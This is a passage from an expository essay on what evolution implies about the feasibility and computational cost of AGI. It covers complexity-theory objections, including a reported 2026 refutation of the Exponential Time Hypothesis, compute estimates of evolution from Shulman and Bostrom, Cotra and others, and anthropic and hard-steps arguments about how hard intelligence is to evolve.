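A defender can reasonably reply that "human-like" means whatever behaviour evolution happened to produce, so evolution did not have to produce any particular behaviour. An engineer who wants human-like behaviour has to reproduce behaviour that already exists, which may be much harder. Evolution's success therefore doesn't show that the engineer's task is easy.

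But this answer limits what the theorem can rule out. An AGI has to perform as well as people, but it doesn't have to behave like them. A chess program that wins with strange moves is as good at chess as one that plays like a grandmaster. If evolution reached general intelligence without aiming at any particular version of it, engineers could presumably settle for a different version too, which is all the evolutionary argument requires.

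Children are a harder case for the theorem. They do have to match an existing target, the language and customs of the people around them, and they manage it within a few years from a limited number of examples. The usual and very plausible explanation is that evolution gave them brains well suited to learning such things. But van Rooij and colleagues' proof covers every possible method, including methods with excellent built-in assumptions. So if the right assumptions make human behaviour learnable for children, human behaviour is not one of the distributions that make AI-by-Learning intractable. The theorem doesn't help to show how hard it would be for engineers to find assumptions as good as those evolution found.

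### The no-free-lunch theorems

The no-free-lunch theorems also concern built-in assumptions, which researchers call inductive biases. The theorems imply that no learning method is better than any other when averaged over all possible problems.

To see why, suppose a learner has seen the answers to three of four yes-or-no questions. Of the 16 possible sets of answers, two fit what the learner has seen, one with yes as the last answer and one with no. If all 16 are equally likely, any prediction about the last question is right half the time, however clever the learner is. The same is true with a million questions.

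The conclusion that general intelligence is impossible, which people sometimes draw from this, depends on treating every possible world as equally likely, including those in which we can learn nothing about the future from the past. In our world, objects mostly keep their shape, nearby points in a photograph tend to have similar colours, and the same physical laws hold from one day to the next. A learner that expects such regularities does better than one that doesn't. Guerzhoy's example is the convolutional neural network, whose design suits natural images and makes it particularly easy to train on them. AIXI's bias towards simple worlds is of the same kind, but much more general.

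Nobody can prove from mathematics alone that the world has this structure. As David Hume argued in the eighteenth century, it could have been otherwise. But evolution's success is good evidence for it. Averaged over all possible problems, natural selection would do no better than random guessing either, so the fact that it produced working eyes and brains suggests that the relevant problems were unusually well suited to search. Engineers work in the same universe, so they can use the same regularities.

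### How people get around NP-hard problems

A looser version of the complexity argument, which needs no theorem about learning, starts from the claim that most problems an intelligent system faces, such as planning, scheduling and proving theorems, are NP-hard. On this view, even a superintelligence could solve only slightly larger cases than people can, and would gain little by it. The essayist Gwern disputes nearly all of the argument's premises in *Complexity no Bar to AI*.

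NP-hardness applies to algorithms that always find an exact answer, even for the worst possible input. People rarely need such an algorithm. Finding the shortest route through a list of cities, known as the travelling salesman problem, is a standard example of an NP-hard problem, yet programs have found exact solutions in cases with up to 85,900 cities. For a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world, programs had found a route within 0.0474% of the best possible by 2007. Closing the last fraction of a percent can take an enormous amount of computing, which hardly any delivery company would pay for.

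Typical inputs are often much easier than the worst ones. Programs for problems like 3-SAT routinely handle cases with millions of rules, and engineers use them in computer security and to check software. *AI and Intro Theory* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2025) describes how this success has changed the advice given to students, who were once told to give up on a problem if it was NP-complete and are now told to try other approaches.

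Engineers can also change the problem. A warehouse robot may be worse than a person at navigating, but the owner can stick barcodes to the floor to guide it. The writer Ramez Naam, whose argument Gwern is answering, gave protein folding as an example of a problem whose difficulty can grow exponentially. AlphaFold 2, an AI system from Google DeepMind, later predicted the structures of many proteins accurately by learning from known structures, without simulating all the physics.

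AI developers make the same kind of compromise. Finding the best possible settings for a neural network is hard in the worst case, but developers only need settings that work well. They find these by adjusting the network a little at a time, which has been enough for every large language model so far.

Approximation has limits, and mathematicians know more about them now than when Gwern wrote. In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that, as a consequence, for many optimisation problems it is NP-hard to get even a slightly better approximation than one of the main existing techniques provides. This result is about worst cases, but it does mean that settling for an approximate solution doesn't always make a problem tractable.

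Gwern also points out that complexity classes ignore constant factors, so one system can run a million times faster than another even though their running times grow at the same rate. That speedup lets a system handle inputs 1,000 times as large if the problem takes n² steps, but only about 20 more variables if it takes 2^n steps. When a problem really does need exponential time, extra speed therefore helps little, and the reply to the complexity argument has to rest mainly on approximation and typical cases.

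A machine can outperform people without escaping these limits, because people face them too. Gwern quotes Aaronson's observation that, to defeat humanity, robots would only need better rules of thumb than evolution gave us, not a way to solve NP problems in general.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

If P ≠ NP, an NP-hard problem needs more than polynomial time. That doesn't prove it needs exponential time, because many growth rates fall between the two. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which states that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on n variables. Hundreds of results about the difficulty of other problems assume ETH.

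The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) is false. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced an algorithm that refutes it, and Anthropic released its own refutation soon afterwards. Computers have checked versions of both proofs. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October, with no human input, while writing 14 million tokens (short pieces of text). A simpler refutation, described in Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026), followed within about a month.

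Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, give the new running time, apart from a polynomial factor, as:

2^O(n log log n / √log n)

The exponent still grows with n, but more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. The "O" means the formula leaves out a constant multiplier in the exponent.

For a 3-SAT problem with a million variables, trying every combination takes 2^1,000,000 steps. With base-2 logarithms, the square root of log n is about 4.46 and log log n is about 4.32, so if the missing constant were 1, the new exponent would be 1,000,000 × 4.32 / 4.46, or about 967,000. This would save a factor of about 10^9,900, but 2^967,000 steps is still far beyond any possible computer. The best earlier methods would be much faster at this size, needing only about 2^390,000 steps. If the constant is more than about 1.03, the new formula gives more steps than trying every combination.

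The real constants are much larger than 1. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, found that the faster of OpenAI's two algorithms does nothing but exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses (a clause is one of the rules). Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, calculated the input size at which Anthropic's algorithm overtakes the best earlier ones. For formulas with as many clauses as variables, he reduced this size from about 2^33,858 clauses to about 2^420, still far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. For 3-SAT in general, his improved estimate is about 2^(8.6 × 10^9) variables. He also proved that no algorithm in a broad family that includes Anthropic's can beat the earlier ones on general 3-SAT below about 2^6,000 variables, so better engineering of the same idea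 won't make it practical.

The refutation shows that an NP-hard problem doesn't necessarily need exponential time, since 3-SAT is NP-hard and doesn't need it. It doesn't show that the other NP-hard problems are any easier. Researchers can translate every problem in NP into 3-SAT, but the translation may add so many variables that the faster 3-SAT algorithm no longer helps. Fortnow and Gasarch point out that the best algorithm for the travelling salesman problem still takes roughly 2^n steps. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) gives other examples, mostly network problems in which the chosen points must all be connected. A natural way to express that condition in 3-SAT turns n points into about n log n variables, and the new algorithm is too slow on that many variables to solve the original problem in subexponential time.

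NP-hardness results are unaffected, because they only relate the difficulty of one problem to that of another. Many results that assumed ETH also still hold in a slightly weaker form. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) derives them from a conjecture that Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt published in 1990. The conjecture rules out any algorithm that solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^p) steps for a fixed power p below 1, such as 0.99. The new algorithms aren't that fast for any such p.

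Van Rooij and colleagues' theorem doesn't depend on ETH either, so the refutation doesn't affect it. But people could once have used ETH to estimate how much computation "intractable" implies, by arguing through 3-SAT that the amount must be exponential, and that argument no longer works. Complexity theory doesn't give engineers a minimum amount of computation for finding an intelligent program that they could compare with a data centre's capacity. Evolution's search is the only completed one anyone can examine, and estimating how much computation it took means counting organisms, neurons and years.

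## How much computation evolution used

We can measure the computation evolution used as the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) a computer would need to repeat evolution. This number depends on how much of the living world the computer has to simulate. Estimates range from about 10^41 FLOP, for counting little more than the nervous systems of tiny worms, to 10^60 FLOP, for simulating every atom.

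### Counting neurons

Shulman and Bostrom begin by excluding most organisms from their estimate. The world contains 4 to 6 × 10^30 bacteria and similar cells, but engineers can run computers on electricity, so they don't need to reinvent the chemistry that powers a cell. If the ideas that matter for AI lie in the structure of nervous systems, only the last billion years or so of evolution are relevant. Eric Baum, however, argued in 2004 that some of the relevant progress came earlier, because the genome's organisation is itself a good format for designs that a search will vary.

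The estimate then uses the number of neurons instead of the number of animals. A genetic algorithm has to score every candidate, and scoring usually takes the most computation. To score a brain, the program has to let it develop, learn and act, so the computation needed depends mainly on how many neurons the program simulates.

There are about 10^19 insects. A honeybee has just under a million neurons, an ant 250,000 and a fruit fly 100,000, while most smaller insects may have only a few thousand. To be generous, Shulman and Bostrom assume that every insect has as many neurons as a fruit fly, which gives a total of 10^24. They multiply this by ten, to 10^25, to allow for small crustaceans, birds, reptiles and mammals.

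Humans hardly affect the total. Before agriculture there were fewer than 10^7 people with fewer than 10^11 neurons each, or under 10^18 altogether. That is less than a ten-millionth of the total, so nearly all the computation in this estimate took place in insects and other small animals.

### From neurons to FLOP

The rest is multiplication:

FLOP = neurons alive at one time × FLOP/s per neuron × seconds of history

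The computation needed to simulate each neuron is by far the least certain of the three. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP/s. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which reproduces the electrical currents through the cell's membrane, takes 1.2 million. Models that divide each neuron into many compartments take 1,000 to 10,000 times more than Hodgkin-Huxley, while models that treat a group of neurons as one unit can take 100 to 1,000 times less than the simple model.

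Shulman and Bostrom imagine simulating a billion years of evolution in one year, so the computer has to run a billion times faster than life did. The table gives the computing power this would require, calculated from their inputs, for the least and most computationally demanding models they mention and two in between.

| Neuron model | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for a one-year run | Total FLOP |
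|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons as units | 1 | 10^34 | 3 × 10^41 |
| Simple neuron | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | 1.2 × 10^6 | 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Many compartments | 1.2 × 10^10 | 10^44 | 4 × 10^51 |

The range they print is 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. The upper bound agrees with the table, but the lower bound is a thousand times too low. A lower bound of 10^31 would require simulating each neuron with a thousandth of a FLOP/s, and every model they list needs more than that. Perhaps they subtracted the last three orders of magnitude twice. The error doesn't affect their conclusion, because the K computer's 10^16 FLOP/s was far short of even 10^31.

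A more serious source of confusion is that the printed range is a rate, although Shulman and Bostrom go on to describe it as the number of neural computations in our evolutionary past, which would be a total. The corrected total over the whole year is 3 × 10^41 to 4 × 10^51 FLOP, so anyone who takes 10^31 as the total will understate the computation by more than ten orders of magnitude.

The total computation is the same however long the run lasts, but a one-year run would have to simulate each second of every animal's life in a nanosecond, enough time for only a few ticks of a modern processor. Much of what a brain does happens in sequence, because one neuron's firing affects whether the next one fires, and extra processors can't speed up steps that each depend on the one before. If a simulated second took 100 such steps, at a nanosecond each, the run would last a century.

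### Cotra's figure of 10^41

The best-known estimate comes from Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Ajeya Cotra made six estimates of the compute needed to train such a system. The evolution anchor is the highest, and it has only three inputs:

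10^21 worms × 10^4 FLOP/s per worm × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP

There are between 10^20 and 10^22 nematodes, the group of worms that includes *C. elegans*. The estimate uses 10,000 FLOP/s per worm because *C. elegans* has about 7,500 synapses. The first neurons probably appeared around 600 million years ago, or roughly 10^16 seconds.

Cotra treats the average ancestor as a nematode because nematodes' nervous systems together do about 10^25 FLOP/s, similar to the 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s of all the people alive today, and there were far fewer people for most of history, while the number of tiny animals probably stayed about the same.

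Cotra's total is about 3,000 times lower than Shulman and Bostrom's total for simple neurons. With 302 neurons per worm, 10^21 worms have 3 × 10^23 neurons, and 10,000 FLOP/s per worm is about 33 FLOP/s per neuron. Shulman and Bostrom assume 33 times as many neurons, 30 times as much computation per neuron and three times as many seconds. Cotra's total is close to their lowest total, 3 × 10^41, but only because their larger number of neurons happens to cancel out the lower computation per neuron in that estimate, so the two results don't confirm each other.

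The 10,000 FLOP/s also assumes that a very crude model of a worm is good enough, although nobody knows which biological details matter. Cotra says she spent less time on the evolution anchor than on any of her other hypotheses. She gives it a weight of 10% and spreads its probability over many orders of magnitude. She also knew of reasons why 10^41 might be too low, such as the computation needed to simulate the DNA of early animals with very few neurons, and of reasons why it might be too high. She assumed they cancel out, which she calls "an easy fudge".

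Later work has often used her numbers with fewer caveats. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation from the research group Epoch AI, takes its range of 10^33 to 10^41 FLOP for training AGI from the distribution in her report. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls such models fragile because they depend on order-of-magnitude guesses about biological computation.

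### The cost of simulating a world

Animals evolved in a real world that nobody had to compute. In *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, Sempere (2022) objects that a simulation of evolution would have to compute the animals' environment as well. Even a program that learns Go needs a simulated board, and an evolving animal would need simulated food, predators and somewhere to live.

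Nuño Sempere doesn't know how detailed the simulated world has to be, so he gives two extremes. At the low end, the video game Minecraft needs about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s. At the high end is an Earth-sized planet with a realistic atmosphere. For the atmosphere alone, he cites a weather supercomputer that runs at 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

Simulating an environment with one copy of Minecraft or one weather model would add little to Cotra's total. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, calculate that running Minecraft's hardware for a billion years would take 5 × 10^27 FLOP. The weather supercomputer would do about 2 × 10^33 in that time, a fifty-millionth of Cotra's total. But one copy of Minecraft can't provide surroundings for 10^21 animals, and a weather model doesn't include food. The computation required depends on how many animals need detailed surroundings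 of their own.

A forum commenter on Sempere's post worked through this. Suppose the environment gets 4 × 10^24 FLOP/s, small enough to be lost in the rounding of Cotra's 10^25. Spread over the Earth's surface, that is about 10^10 FLOP/s per square metre, enough to give every ten-metre square the equivalent of a high-end graphics card, but only a few thousand FLOP/s for each worm. Giving every worm a modest graphics card of 10^11 FLOP/s would raise the total to about 10^48 FLOP, and the environment would then need ten million times more computation than the brains.

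The commenter doubts that the worms matter much and would provide detailed surroundings only for larger animals. That may be right, but worms account for nearly all the computation in Cotra's estimate. If their brains are essential to the search, their surroundings probably are too.

In a passage quoted in the same discussion, Cotra writes that game-playing AI systems use roughly as much computation as the games they play, and that the environment for a text-only system takes almost none. She thinks running the model would probably still take most of the computation in a rich simulated world, though she is less sure of this. Shulman and Bostrom add that an artificial environment could be better than a natural one if its designers built it to reward abstract reasoning instead of fast reflexes. They also consider avoiding simulation by giving the evolving programs robot bodies in the real world,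 but then each generation would take as long as it does in nature, and important steps might take millions of years.

Some critics want to simulate all organisms and their surroundings atom by atom. One blogger, whose calculation Ahuja and Schmidt report, starts with 10^10 people of 10^28 atoms each, multiplies by a million to include other organisms and the environment, and allows one FLOP per atom per second. Over 10^16 seconds, that makes 10^60 FLOP. Even this is far too low for a real molecular simulation, which typically uses time steps of about a femtosecond and so needs about 10^15 steps per simulated second. At one FLOP per atom per step, the total is 10^75 FLOP.

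### Selection for everything except intelligence

The neuron count also includes a lot of activity that did nothing to improve brains. If an animal with an excellent brain died of a parasite, a simulation of evolution would still have to compute all of that brain's activity, even though the death is not evidence of how good the brain was.

Shulman and Bostrom list many inefficiencies of this kind. Immune systems and parasites keep evolving against each other, which uses up selection on traits unrelated to intelligence. Large brains need energy and take longer to mature, so selection often favours the less intelligent animal, especially where most animals die before they could benefit from learning. Mutations that have always been lethal keep occurring. Species also get stuck with designs that no small change can improve, whereas an engineer could set gradually harder tests to keep a population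 improving.

Cotra gives another reason to expect large savings. The size of an animal population depends on the available food and space, not on what would make the search efficient, so most populations were probably much larger than a well-designed search would need.

Shulman and Bostrom say the savings could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. The choice makes an enormous difference:

| Starting estimate | No savings | 5 orders | 10 orders | 25 orders |
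|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom, cheapest neurons | 3 × 10^41 | 3 × 10^36 | 3 × 10^31 | 3 × 10^16 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, simple neurons | 3 × 10^44 | 3 × 10^39 | 3 × 10^34 | 3 × 10^19 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, most detailed neurons | 4 × 10^51 | 4 × 10^46 | 4 × 10^41 | 4 × 10^26 |
| Cotra | 10^41 | 10^36 | 10^31 | 10^16 |

The largest saving, 25 orders of magnitude, is very hard to believe. Shulman and Bostrom's estimate has 10^25 neurons active for a billion years, equivalent to 10^23 years of activity in a single human brain. Reducing that by 25 orders of magnitude leaves less than four days of one brain's activity, whichever neuron model one uses, and the whole search, including every failed design, would have to fit into that. A saving of 10 orders leaves 10^13 years of brain activity, or about 300 billion lives of 30 years, which at least sounds like enough.

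Engineers could also save computation by starting the simulation later in the history of life. Hannun (2021), in *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence*, explains that an early start needs few assumptions but a huge amount of computation, while a late start requires the designer to work out by hand what evolution had already produced. Hannun suggests beginning with something like the first large multicellular organisms, about a billion years ago. Life is only about four times older than that, so the shorter history saves little by itself. The main benefit is that the designer can supply working cells and heredity without simulating how they arose.

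### Counting all of life's chemistry

Other estimates instead include every cell. Yampolskiy (2018), in *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?*, asks why nobody has evolved a useful program from scratch. In one experiment he describes, a genetic algorithm took 5,700 generations to produce a program that prints "hi", and more than six million for one that prints "I love all humans". One explanation he considers very likely is that the experiments used far too little computation compared with nature.

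Roman Yampolskiy doesn't produce a new total of his own. He relies on other people's, including Shulman and Bostrom's range, which he repeats with its low end uncorrected, and a calculation by Mahoney that covers all cells:

1. The Earth has about 10^31 cells, mostly bacteria, with about 10^6 base pairs of DNA each. That makes 10^37 base pairs.
2. Cells copy themselves about once every 10^6 seconds, so they have done so about 10^11 times in three billion years.
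3. Life has therefore copied about 10^48 base pairs. Counting the work of making RNA and proteins too, the total is nearer 10^50 operations.

Yampolskiy concludes that this is far more than computers can do now or in the near future, and that on some assumptions it may never be possible. But he also attributes the failure to evolve software to the nature of programs, since a small change to working code usually breaks it. If that is the main obstacle, even far more computation might not help much.

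*An Estimate of the Total DNA in the Biosphere* calculates that if cells were reading all their DNA at once, they would process about 10^39 bases per second. At that rate, they would process 10^56 bases over three billion years, a million times Mahoney's total for the same chemistry. The true figure must be lower because cells read only part of their DNA at any moment, but nobody knows how large that part is.

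The most useful recent estimate, from Lloyd and Reilly's *Natural Intelligence* (2025), counts each chemical bond that an organism makes or breaks as one "bio-op". Photosynthesis captures 10^14 to 10^15 watts, and dividing this by the energy of a typical bond gives 10^33 to 10^35 bio-ops per second. At that rate, life has performed 10^50 to 10^52 bio-ops over four billion years. *Life's Energy and Information* attributes a figure of 10^35 bits per second to Gorshkov, but that figure is also based on photosynthesis, so it isn't independent support for the estimate.

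In *Computational capacity of life in relation to the universe*, Kurian objects that estimates based on neurons leave out organisms without them. According to ZME Science, he puts the total for all organisms with complex cells at about 10^60 operations. Lloyd and Reilly explain that this is an upper figure, calculated by assuming that organisms devote their entire mass-energy to computing, which no living thing comes close to doing.

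Bio-ops have no fixed conversion rate to FLOPs. Lloyd and Reilly count about 10^19 bio-ops per second in a human brain, 10,000 times Carlsmith's central estimate of the FLOP/s needed to match one. They nevertheless treat life's 10^50 bio-ops as a kind of training for natural intelligence, and suggest that it may be too soon to expect AI to be as efficient and sophisticated. Treating all those bio-ops as training greatly overstates how much life's chemistry contributed to evolution's search. A blade of grass makes and breaks a vast number of chemical bonds just to stay alive, and these affect selection only through whether the plant leaves offspring.

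The energy available to evolution can also give an upper limit on the FLOP it used. Ahuja and Schmidt describe a method by Ege Erdil, who starts with the 4 × 10^24 joules of sunlight that Earth receives each year and applies Landauer's limit. He then reduces the result to account for wasted sunlight, the inefficiency of real systems and the many bits erased in each FLOP, and gets 10^45 FLOP over a billion years.

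Ahuja and Schmidt try to lower this ceiling by assuming that Earth turns energy into computation as efficiently as a human brain does. They get 6 × 10^40 FLOP, or 2 × 10^40 if they use the whole body's energy consumption. Neither number follows from the inputs they describe. A billion years of sunlight is 4 × 10^33 joules, and a 20-watt brain that does 10^15 FLOP/s gets 5 × 10^13 FLOP from each joule. Multiplying these gives 2 × 10^47 FLOP, about three million times their result, so their calculation gives no reason to think Cotra's 10^41 is too high.

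### Whether evolution provides an upper bound

Evolution's success shows that a whole planet, with its oceans, its parasites and every molecule in every neuron, was enough to produce human intelligence. Simulating all of that exactly might take more than 10^75 FLOP. A simulation that uses less computation leaves things out, so evolution's success doesn't show that it would also produce human intelligence.

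Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 20 hours trying to estimate how much computation a minimal environment would take. They gave up partly because an estimate for a smaller world with fewer animals would reflect their guess about what might be enough, not what evolution took. One participant in the forum discussion thinks AI probably doesn't need all of nature's complexity, but argues that an upper bound should include it anyway because only the full version is known to have worked.

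By this standard, 10^41 FLOP isn't an upper bound. The estimate assumes that crude models of neurons are good enough, that simulating the environment takes almost no computation, and that Earth wasn't unusually lucky. Cotra thinks it very likely that 10^41 FLOP or less would be enough to train a transformative system with the methods of 2020. That is a judgement about machine learning, and it doesn't depend on her estimate for worms. It may well be right, because engineers don't have to repeat evolution. GPT-4's training took an estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about as much as the worms in Cotra's estimate perform in two seconds.

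For a rerun of evolution, 10^52 FLOP is a safer estimate. It is enough to simulate nervous systems for a billion years using Shulman and Bostrom's most detailed neuron model, and adding a graphics card's worth of computation for every worm would increase the total by less than a thousandth. The estimate still assumes that no finer detail matters. It also covers only one attempt, which could fail if intelligence evolved on Earth by luck.

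## What one success on Earth shows about difficulty

Anyone who asks how hard it is for intelligence to evolve will find that it evolved on their own planet, even if it fails to evolve nearly everywhere else. Because of this observation selection effect, we can't judge the difficulty from Earth alone.

Shulman and Bostrom use the name Non-hard Intelligence for the hypothesis that most planets with life develop human-level minds, and Hard Intelligence for the hypothesis that only 1 in 10^1000 does. The evolution of human-level minds on Earth fits both hypotheses equally well.

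Most evolved traits don't have this problem. Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, contrasts intelligence with sonar. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would expect to live on a planet without it, so finding it in bats and dolphins is good evidence that it isn't. The same reasoning fails for intelligence, because we could never have found ourselves on a planet where it hadn't evolved.

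### Two rules for reasoning from one's own existence

Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two leading approaches with an example called God's Coin Toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. Each person wakes up alone in a numbered room. You know all this, and you discover that your room is one of the first ten. How likely is heads?

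The Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) is the rule that you should reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers who actually exist in some reference class, such as "humans" or "intelligent beings". Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. You were certain to be in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but had only a 10 in 1,000 chance of being there if it landed tails. Learning that you are in one of those ten rooms therefore makes heads 100 times as likely as tails, a probability of 100/101, or about 99%.

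The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) adds that your existence is evidence for hypotheses with more observers. Tails creates 100 times as many people, so before you see the number, tails is 100 times as likely as heads. The number then favours heads by a factor of 100, as before, so the two factors cancel and the probability of heads is 50%.

Suppose a radio station tosses a coin and phones one random listener on heads, or 100 on tails. If your phone rings, tails is 100 times as likely as heads. The self-indication assumption (SIA) treats existing like getting that call. The obvious objection is that listeners the station doesn't phone still exist, whereas nobody was waiting to find out whether they would exist.

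The two rules give very different answers when applied to evolution. With SSA and a reference class of evolved intelligent beings, every member finds that intelligence evolved on their planet under either hypothesis, so the observation favors neither. Non-hard Intelligence predicts 10^1000 times as many planets with observers like us, so SIA favors it by that factor. Even if all the other evidence made Hard Intelligence a trillion trillion times more probable, someone using SIA would still favor Non-hard Intelligence by a factor of 10^976.

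It is suspicious that anyone could learn this much about biology without looking at a single fossil. SIA has other consequences like this. Anyone who gives even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain that we live in one. SIA can also turn a slight suspicion that we live in a computer simulation into near certainty, since simulated people with our experiences could vastly outnumber real ones.

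SSA has problems too. Its answer depends on the reference class. In God's Coin Toss, the probability of heads goes back to 50% if the class includes only people who already know that they are in the first ten rooms. SSA also leads to the Doomsday Argument, which replaces room numbers with birth order and concludes that humanity probably has a shorter future than we would otherwise think. Several philosophers arrived at SIA while looking for a way to avoid that conclusion.

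SIA almost rules out intelligence being extremely hard to evolve, so someone who accepts it has all the support they need for the premise that intelligence was "non-hard" for evolution. It doesn't imply that intelligence evolves as easily as possible, because we live on an old planet in a galaxy with no visible aliens, and few observers would see that if intelligence evolved quickly everywhere. But SIA is contested, so it would be unwise to rest the whole argument on it. Without SIA, the case has to come from facts about Earth that the selection effect doesn't guarantee.

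### Clever animals outside the human line

The selection effect guarantees that each step needed for human intelligence happened at least once among our ancestors, but not that anything similar happened twice or in any other branch of life.

Octopuses are the most striking case. Their last common ancestor with us lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike animal with a very primitive nervous system. Since then, octopuses have evolved more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles, along with good memories, visual communication and tool use. Crows and ravens separated from our line about 300 million years ago. One captive crow, Betty, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube, without training. Elephants, which separated from our line about 100 million years ago, use tools, have some number sense and recognise themselves in mirrors.

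Learning and tool use appear in separate branches of the evolutionary tree, which makes it much less likely that either was the great barrier to intelligence. The probability that intelligence is hard to evolve is the sum of the probabilities of all the ways it could be hard, so each one we eliminate lowers the total.

Recent work on brain circuits supports this. In 2025, Eneritz Rueda-Alaña and colleagues reported in *Science* that birds and mammals have similar circuits for processing sensory information in the pallium, the upper part of the forebrain, but build them at different stages of development and in different regions. This suggests that the circuits evolved separately. In another *Science* paper that year, Bastienne Zaremba and colleagues found that chickens share most of their types of inhibitory neuron with mammals and reptiles, while many of their excitatory neurons have diverged.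 Birds and mammals therefore seem to have started with some of the same types of neuron.

Those shared parts are the main weakness of the evidence from convergence. Eyes evolved many times, but all of them use opsin proteins and some of the same regulatory genes, which were already present in a common ancestor. The same may be true of intelligence. Nervous systems of the kind we share with octopuses evolved only once, as far as Shulman and Bostrom know, so they could have been arbitrarily hard to evolve. The wormlike ancestor might also, by extraordinary luck, have had some obscure feature that later made large brains possible, and every clever animal alive today would have inherited it.

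Another possibility is that crows and octopuses think in ways that don't scale. A conventional chess program beats any human at chess, but nobody can turn it into a scientist by making it bigger. If crow and octopus brains are like that, how easily they evolved is only weak evidence about the difficulty of human-level intelligence.

### Why there is no second human-level species

No other animal has reached our level of intelligence, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that the last stretch of evolution towards it was hard. People have caused mass extinctions, all other hominids are gone, and we occupy the niche of dominant tool-user. If the first species to reach human level usually prevents a second from appearing, most civilisations will find themselves alone however easy that stretch was.

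Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) make a similar point about Neanderthals in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*. Researchers still debate whether modern humans drove Neanderthals to extinction. If we did, Earth may have had two species with human-like intelligence until fairly recently. But the two were so closely related that they would hardly count as independent successes.

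Shulman and Bostrom say that estimating the true rate would require the same kind of statistical correction that researchers apply to disasters that would have wiped us out. Thomas (2024) disputes that correction in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, arguing that our inability to observe such disasters in our own past does not bias estimates of their risk.

### What the dates show

The timing of evolution gives a different kind of evidence. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that intelligence took about half of the Sun's lifetime to appear on Earth. He saw no reason why the typical time for intelligence to evolve on a planet like ours should be close to the lifetime of a star. If it were much shorter, we should find ourselves on a much younger planet. If it were far longer, most planets would never produce intelligence, and on the few that did, it would appear near the end of the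 planet's habitable period. Carter concluded that intelligence is rare and that our ancestors had passed through one or two very improbable steps.

The hard-steps model makes this precise. A hard step is a change whose expected waiting time is longer than the planet stays habitable. Suppose life has to pass *n* of them in order within a habitable period *T*, and step *i* has a small constant chance *r*ᵢ of happening each year. Because every step is so unlikely, the chance that they happen in particular years *t*₁, *t*₂, ..., *t*ₙ is close to:

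*r*₁ × *r*₂ × ... × *r*ₙ

The dates don't appear in this product, so every ordered set of dates is about equally likely. This is like throwing *n* darts at random at a timeline and numbering them from left to right. The darts cut the timeline into *n* + 1 gaps, including the one after the last dart, and each gap has an average length of *T*/(*n* + 1). Adding up the chances of all possible sets of dates gives a total chance of success of *r*₁*r*₂...*r*ₙ*T*ⁿ/*n*!.

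The difficulty of the steps affects how many planets succeed, but has almost no effect on when those steps happen on the planets that do. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Shulman and Bostrom quote, compares this to picking five locks in a row with only an hour to open them all. Among the successes, a lock that normally takes 100 hours will take about as long on average as one that normally takes ten. Even a lock that normally takes a million years would, in those cases, take an average of about 12 to 18 minutes.

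The date of our arrival limits the likely number of hard steps. Carter assumed that Earth would stay habitable for as long as the Sun kept burning steadily, but in later models it has only about another billion years. That would put us about four fifths of the way through a window of 5.5 billion years. If *n* hard steps happen at random times within that window, the chance that they all fall in the first four fifths is 0.8ⁿ, which shrinks as *n* grows.

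| Hard steps | Average gap (billion years) | Chance of finishing this early |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 80% |
| 3 | 1.4 | 51% |
| 5 | 0.9 | 33% |
| 7 | 0.7 | 21% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 11% |
| 20 | 0.26 | 1% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 1 in 5 billion |

So the model allows a handful of hard steps, perhaps ten, but not hundreds. This rules out the idea that evolution needed a long series of lucky breaks from the first cell to humans. It doesn't rule out Hard Intelligence, because a single step with odds of 1 in 10^1000 would leave the same dates as a step with odds of 1 in 10.

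### Mills and colleagues' alternative

Carter dismissed the idea that intelligence evolves easily, because he found it "hard to think of any particular reason" why it would then have taken so long to appear on Earth. Mills and colleagues, who include geologists and astronomers, reply that Earth's history suggests several reasons. Their main example is oxygen.

For roughly the first half of Earth's history, the atmosphere had almost no oxygen. Oxygen built up slowly after photosynthesis evolved, and settled near its present level only about 400 million years ago. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, people can't live for long where oxygen is below 53 to 59% of today's level. Open fires need about 88% of today's level. On these figures, Earth has been reliably suitable for humans for only the last 9% or so of its history. Complex cells and animals need much less oxygen, but they still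 couldn't evolve until some had built up.

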